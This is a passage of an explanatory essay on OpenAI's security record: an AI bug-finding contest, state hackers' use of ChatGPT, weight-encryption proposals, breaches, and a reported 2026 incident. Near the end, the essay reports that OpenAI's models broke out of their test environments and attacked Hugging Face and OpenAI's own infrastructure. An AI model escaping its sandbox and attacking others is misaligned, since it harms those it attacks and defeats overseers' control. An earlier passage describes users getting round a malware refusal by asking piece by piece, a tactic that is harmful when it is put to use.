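Knight was right about the prompts. Only $82,000 of the $359,000 went to language models, and the rest paid for ordinary computing. All seven teams used fuzzing, a technique Knight had once used on radios. Trail of Bits, which came second, deliberately avoided the most advanced reasoning models and gave cheaper ones small, well-defined tasks.

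Reliability mattered even more. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, and built most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems stopped working. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. Theori, which finished third, would have come second without its accuracy penalties.

Zhang and colleagues then checked how hard the planted flaws were. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind the winning team, but their findings reflect poorly on the contest. Plain fuzzing under laboratory conditions found 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running a model from early 2025, patched 33 when the researchers gave it the crashing inputs. They concluded that a system that reliably applied these basic techniques would have placed in the top three.

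In their experiment, Claude Code and a second patching agent together used about $340 worth of model time. Some of their patches passed every automatic check but were still wrong, so two people read every patch, which took two person-weeks.

The contest shows that a machine can go from unfamiliar code to a working patch without help, and on average the systems submitted a patch within 45 minutes. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so the scores are best treated as a minimum for what current systems can do. But the percentages could be calculated only because the organizers planted the flaws and knew how many there were. Nobody knows how many real flaws those programs contain, so the 18 they found could be most of them or very few. The organizers also supplied harnesses, which are small programs that feed inputs into the software under test. An ordinary project may not have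 them.

The organizers planted a single flaw in XZ Utils, one of the programs in the final. The real attack on XZ worked because the program's developer trusted the wrong person, which a planted bug can't reproduce. The contest also had no attackers, and it ended when a system submitted a patch. It therefore provides no evidence about whether maintainers would accept the patches, how soon users would install them, or whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools.

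### Five state-affiliated groups

OpenAI's evidence about attackers comes from watching its customers. On February 14, 2024, working with Microsoft, it announced that it had closed accounts belonging to five state-affiliated groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) listed Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon from China, Crimson Sandstorm from Iran, Emerald Sleet from North Korea and Forest Blizzard from Russia. The names come from Microsoft, which uses a different kind of weather for each country.

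The state hackers mostly used the models for routine tasks like translating documents, looking things up, fixing bugs in their code and writing simple scripts. Forest Blizzard read up on satellite communications and radar imaging. Emerald Sleet looked for experts on defense in the Asia-Pacific region and drafted text it could use in phishing (tricking people with fake messages). Some requests were closer to hacking, such as Crimson Sandstorm's questions about how malware avoids detection.

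OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what free tools without AI could already do. It based this on the groups' own requests and on earlier tests of GPT-4 by outside security experts. OpenAI credited such investigations to four teams, including Knight's security team, but his personal role is unknown.

The conclusion was reasonable for GPT-4 in early 2024, but it is now out of date. In October 2025 OpenAI still thought that most bad actors were using AI to speed up old methods, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. Some had become more persistent. When the model refused to write malware, Russian-language users asked for it piece by piece.

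Microsoft's assessment a year later was much more pessimistic. In its annual threat report, covering July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) wrote that AI is shortening attacks, making sophisticated methods cheaper, and starting to automate more of the steps in an attack. In Infosecurity Magazine, Coker (2026) reported Microsoft's warning that attackers had gained the advantage. In its own list of takeaways, which is more balanced, Microsoft adds that the same abilities can speed up defense. Microsoft sells security products, so it has a reason to alarm its customers and then reassure them.

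OpenAI's reports from February and October 2026 seem mild by comparison, dealing mainly with scams and covert propaganda. The February case closest to hacking involved a set of accounts, probably Chinese, that drafted emails to US officials and policy analysts under the name of a fake consulting firm.

Part of the explanation is that the two companies observe different things. OpenAI sees what people type into its models, while Microsoft sees attacks on its customers' computers, whichever model helped to prepare them, though it often has to infer that AI was involved. OpenAI can't see a group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, and a competent intelligence service has good reason to do that for its most sensitive work. The five groups of 2024 are therefore a selected sample, limited to groups that were willing to type their questions into an American company's product.

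In June 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it was "only one part" of the world of AI, and welcomed reports from Google and Anthropic that gave a fuller picture. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that the attackers OpenAI caught typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the plan. One cluster of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Anthropic had separately reported a group that OpenAI had already banned, so the group was probably using both companies' models.

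The clearest case is in OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later returned for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. These status reports, which OpenAI saw only because the user brought them to ChatGPT, described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on the operation's own machines.

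## Protecting OpenAI and its model weights from attackers

Knight said far less in public about protecting OpenAI than about using AI for defense. *Securing the Black Box* (De la Garza, Knight and colleagues, 2024), a podcast episode with the security chiefs of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, covered how language models change attack and defense and how governments misuse them, which are mostly questions about security outside OpenAI.

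Knight's clearest statements about OpenAI itself are two short quotations in a July 2024 New York Times article, which also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The article discussed fears that China could steal AI technology, and noted that OpenAI cannot legally turn people away because of their nationality. "We need the best and brightest minds working on this technology," Knight said, adding that this brought some risks the company had to figure out. He also said OpenAI had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT".

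Knight accepted some insider risk in order to hire well. A lab that hires this way has to be careful about what each employee can access, and OpenAI's critics have raised that point repeatedly since then.

### Encrypting the weights until they reach the chip

OpenAI set out its technical ideas in May 2024 in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. The company published the post without naming individual authors, so Knight's part in it is unknown. He did promote its first idea, confidential computing for GPUs, when encouraging researchers to apply for grants.

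OpenAI can't keep its model weights offline like some other very valuable secrets, because ChatGPT and the company's researchers both need running copies. Certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites' identities, can lock their master keys in guarded offline hardware and split a key so that several people have to cooperate to use it. A lab can encrypt its stored weights, but it has to decrypt them before use, and a thief who controls the machine at that moment can copy them.

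OpenAI proposed moving decryption into the GPU itself. Each chip would carry its own secret key. Before a chip receives any weights, it uses that key to sign a record of its identity and software, much like the one in Mithril Security's prototype. The lab checks the record against its list of authorized chips. If it matches, the lab sends the chip the key that decrypts the weights, encrypted so that only that chip can read it. The weights stay encrypted as they pass through storage, the network and the host computer, and become readable only inside the GPU.

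A hacker who took over the host computer would get an unreadable file. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a similar design, in which hardware firewalls around part of the GPU's memory also keep out the cloud company's administrators. But the scheme doesn't stop an attacker who can add a chip to the authorized list, or who steals an employee's login and uses the model.

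It also depends heavily on the chip being secure. OpenAI conceded that the equivalent technology for ordinary processors had had vulnerabilities, and that success with GPUs was "far from given". Sella Nevo, whose team at the research institute RAND studied the theft of model weights, called machine learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. He said that GPU firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, usually goes unaudited.

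Labs have since made the problem harder by buying more kinds of chips. Jang notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that OpenAI made deals with Broadcom and AMD in October 2025 to supplement its Nvidia hardware, and that Google's AI chips did not yet support this kind of protection. A thief needs only one readable copy of the weights, so encrypting them perfectly on one supplier's chips helps little if another supplier's chips expose them.

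The other five measures deal with the surroundings. OpenAI wanted to run its most sensitive workloads disconnected from the internet, which leaves a thief with fewer ways in and no easy way to send the weights out. It also wanted guarantees that neither a cloud provider's other customers nor the provider's own engineers could access those workloads. Sharing hardware is risky even if nobody breaks the encryption. Nevo gave the example of RSA, a common encryption method. A computer running RSA uses different amounts of electricity for multiplying and squaring, so someone who measures its power consumption can work out the secret key.

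For data centers, OpenAI suggested banning devices that can carry data in or out, requiring two people for sensitive tasks, and developing a remote "kill switch" that isolates the building or wipes its data. The kill switch would need careful guarding, because an attacker who triggered it could take the service down. OpenAI also suggested audits designed for AI, the use of AI in defense, and research into breaking all of these protections, on the assumption that any one of them would sometimes fail.

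Most of these measures were proposals, but a month later OpenAI described the protections it already had on its research supercomputers. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists access that expires after a set time, a requirement that several people approve infrastructure changes, and special controls for unreleased weights. These measures sensibly limit what one person can do, but some people still have access.

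### How much protection is enough

Nevo offered a simple calculation about those people. Suppose a lab gives 50 employees permission to read the weights, and each one is 98% certain not to steal them. If the employees act independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

With ten employees, the chance that at least one is willing to steal would be 18%. Nevo made up the 98% figure, and it covers no particular period of time, so the result isn't a forecast. But it shows why reducing the number of people with access helps even when all of them seem trustworthy. Requiring two people for access also helps, because on the same assumptions the chance that at least two of the 50 are willing to steal is about 26%, and those two would still have to find each other.

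Model weights are valuable enough to make bribery worthwhile. Nevo cited an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, while running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief could also train the safeguards out of a stolen copy.

RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, came out the same month as OpenAI's proposals. It defines five security levels, each by the attackers it should probably stop.

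| Level | Attackers a lab at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals, alone or in small teams, making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organizations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The two documents recommend many of the same measures, including confidential computing and outside testing. The RAND scale also provides a way to judge how much security is enough. OpenAI didn't say which attackers its measures would stop or when it planned to have them in place, so outsiders can't tell from its list whether the company is on schedule.

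Little solid public evidence shows where labs now stand on the scale. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes frontier labs as still trying to reach SL5, the top level, and calls encrypted weights an important step toward it. This places the labs below SL5 but doesn't show how far below. Actual break-ins are more informative, though few directly tested the protection of the weights.

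### The 2023 breach

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting that April, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The Times reported it 15 months later, citing two people familiar with the incident.

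According to those people, the executives did not disclose the hack publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security because, as far as they knew, the hacker was a private individual who was not working for a foreign government.

The first reason is normal for a company, but it doesn't account for the theft of research. The second is weaker because it's hard to find out who is behind an intrusion, and OpenAI didn't ask the FBI, which is better at this than an AI lab. Even if the executives were right about the hacker, it isn't reassuring that one person acting alone could get that far.

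After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on keeping future AI from causing serious harm, wrote to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but that the real reason was political. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation", and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

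Outsiders can't determine why OpenAI fired him, and knowing the reason wouldn't show whether his memo was right. The breach supports his memo on research secrets but is little evidence about model weights, since the hacker never got near them.

How much this mattered in 2023 is also debatable. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands, which was a reasonable view of the models of the time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, by August 2026, OpenAI had determined that its upcoming Astra model might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity capabilities. Someone who stole a model with such capabilities could use it to carry out skilled cyberattacks.

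In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent its employees phishing emails earlier that year. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached a file containing malware. OpenAI said its defenses had kept the messages out of corporate inboxes. The group had also written to employees' personal addresses, which a company's email filters do not cover.

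In March 2025, while Knight was still in charge of security, OpenAI said it shared what it learned from such campaigns with other labs. It had also hired the security firm SpecterOps to run continuous simulated attacks on its office systems, its cloud and its live products. The company raised its top reward for reporting a flaw from $20,000 to $100,000.

### One repository, many readers

Some employees thought the bigger problem was how much everyone inside the company could see. Five people told Reuters that staff had been raising concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Staff had gone to top executives and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

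Their main example was the monorepo, a single repository that held most of OpenAI's code. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own job. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

Companies use monorepos partly because a program is easier to change when all the code it depends on is in one place. OpenAI's monorepo was also so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some thieves. AI agents have removed that protection, because tedium doesn't stop them from searching a huge codebase. Knight had wanted models to read his logs for much the same reason.

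OpenAI answered that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo did not contain all of its code, critical details of its models, or the weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

Both accounts can be true. Keeping the weights elsewhere is the most important precaution, and nothing in the Reuters article suggests that anyone has stolen them. But the company decides what counts as "critical details", and a competitor could learn a lot from code that the company doesn't include.

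Before Reuters published these complaints in November 2026, outside researchers had shown how a non-employee might reach that code. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, reports that the security startup Hacktron started from a bug in OpenAI's community forum and reached the monorepo in under 72 hours. With help from Anthropic's Claude models, the researchers combined two critical vulnerabilities and took over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One employee had connected OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to the repository, which gave the researchers access. They submitted one harmless proposed change and stopped, without reading the source code or testing how much further they could go.

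Hacktron is roughly the kind of attacker that RAND's SL2 is meant to stop, a small professional team with a few days to spend on an attack. It reached code rather than weights, so the episode doesn't show that OpenAI's protection of its weights falls below SL2. But it suggests that opening a repository to many employees can also expose its contents to outsiders.

Knight ran security for much of the period the five people described. They complained about senior management's priorities, and it is unclear from their complaint whether he had argued for tighter controls, approved the existing ones, or both at different times. His claim that OpenAI invested in security years before ChatGPT doesn't contradict their claim that it didn't invest enough.

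### Insiders and the models themselves

Knight had left by the time of the next warnings. In September 2026 the Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives because they thought OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's reprint of the opening of that report, reports that executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organizations.

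In *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the same report, Yang (2026) adds that employees said Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the current CISO, made most day-to-day security decisions. Yang also notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed escapes by their own models, so the failure was not unique to OpenAI.

The escapes complicate the 2024 plan, which treated the model as the thing to protect. Encryption keeps the weights from unauthorized people, but a model under test is already running on an authorized chip, inside the systems an outside hacker is trying to reach, and testers often give it tools and some freedom to use them. Brockman wrote that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had also penetrated OpenAI's research infrastructure, using previously unknown flaws and leaked passwords.

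One of the old proposals, cutting a system off from the internet, works against both dangers. It makes it harder for a thief to send the weights out and for a model to attack anyone outside. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* lists network isolation among the controls OpenAI introduced after the incident, along with tighter sandboxes and continuous security testing.

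On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It reported the device to the FBI and fired an engineer, whom federal agents arrested on October 9. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He has not been convicted.

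According to the complaint, cameras had recorded the engineer near the room about half a dozen times in September, though he had no authority to enter it. The room had no camera until OpenAI added one, which filmed him checking behind the television. A court filing that Reuters described also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to look up which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

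If the allegations are true, he didn't need to take any of those things. Encryption and separate repositories don't protect information shared in a face-to-face conversation. Like the monorepo, the internal AI tool lets employees find things quickly, whatever their reason for looking.

OpenAI had by then started to put substantial resources into the problem. One person told Reuters that in August the product executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto improving its security infrastructure. On November 2 OpenAI announced another "security sprint", in which its own staff and researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to attack the company's defenses.

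Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, thinks this kind of effort will fail because of competition. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat comes from the country's greatest adversaries. OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company was one of the most targeted organizations in the world, that it invested heavily in security, and that its recent actions showed the program "doing its job".

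That reply fits OpenAI's handling of the recorder, which it found within days and traced to a suspect, but not the Hugging Face attack, which followed a warning that executives had set aside to keep a release on schedule. Another spokesperson told the Times that the company took every security report seriously but needed to improve faster.

DePue's "can't" is too strong. After the attack, OpenAI paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, as well as internal activities involving Astra, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It gave up speed in a close race, but it did so after its models had broken into another company. Earlier, when it had only two employees' emails to go on, OpenAI had refused a smaller delay.
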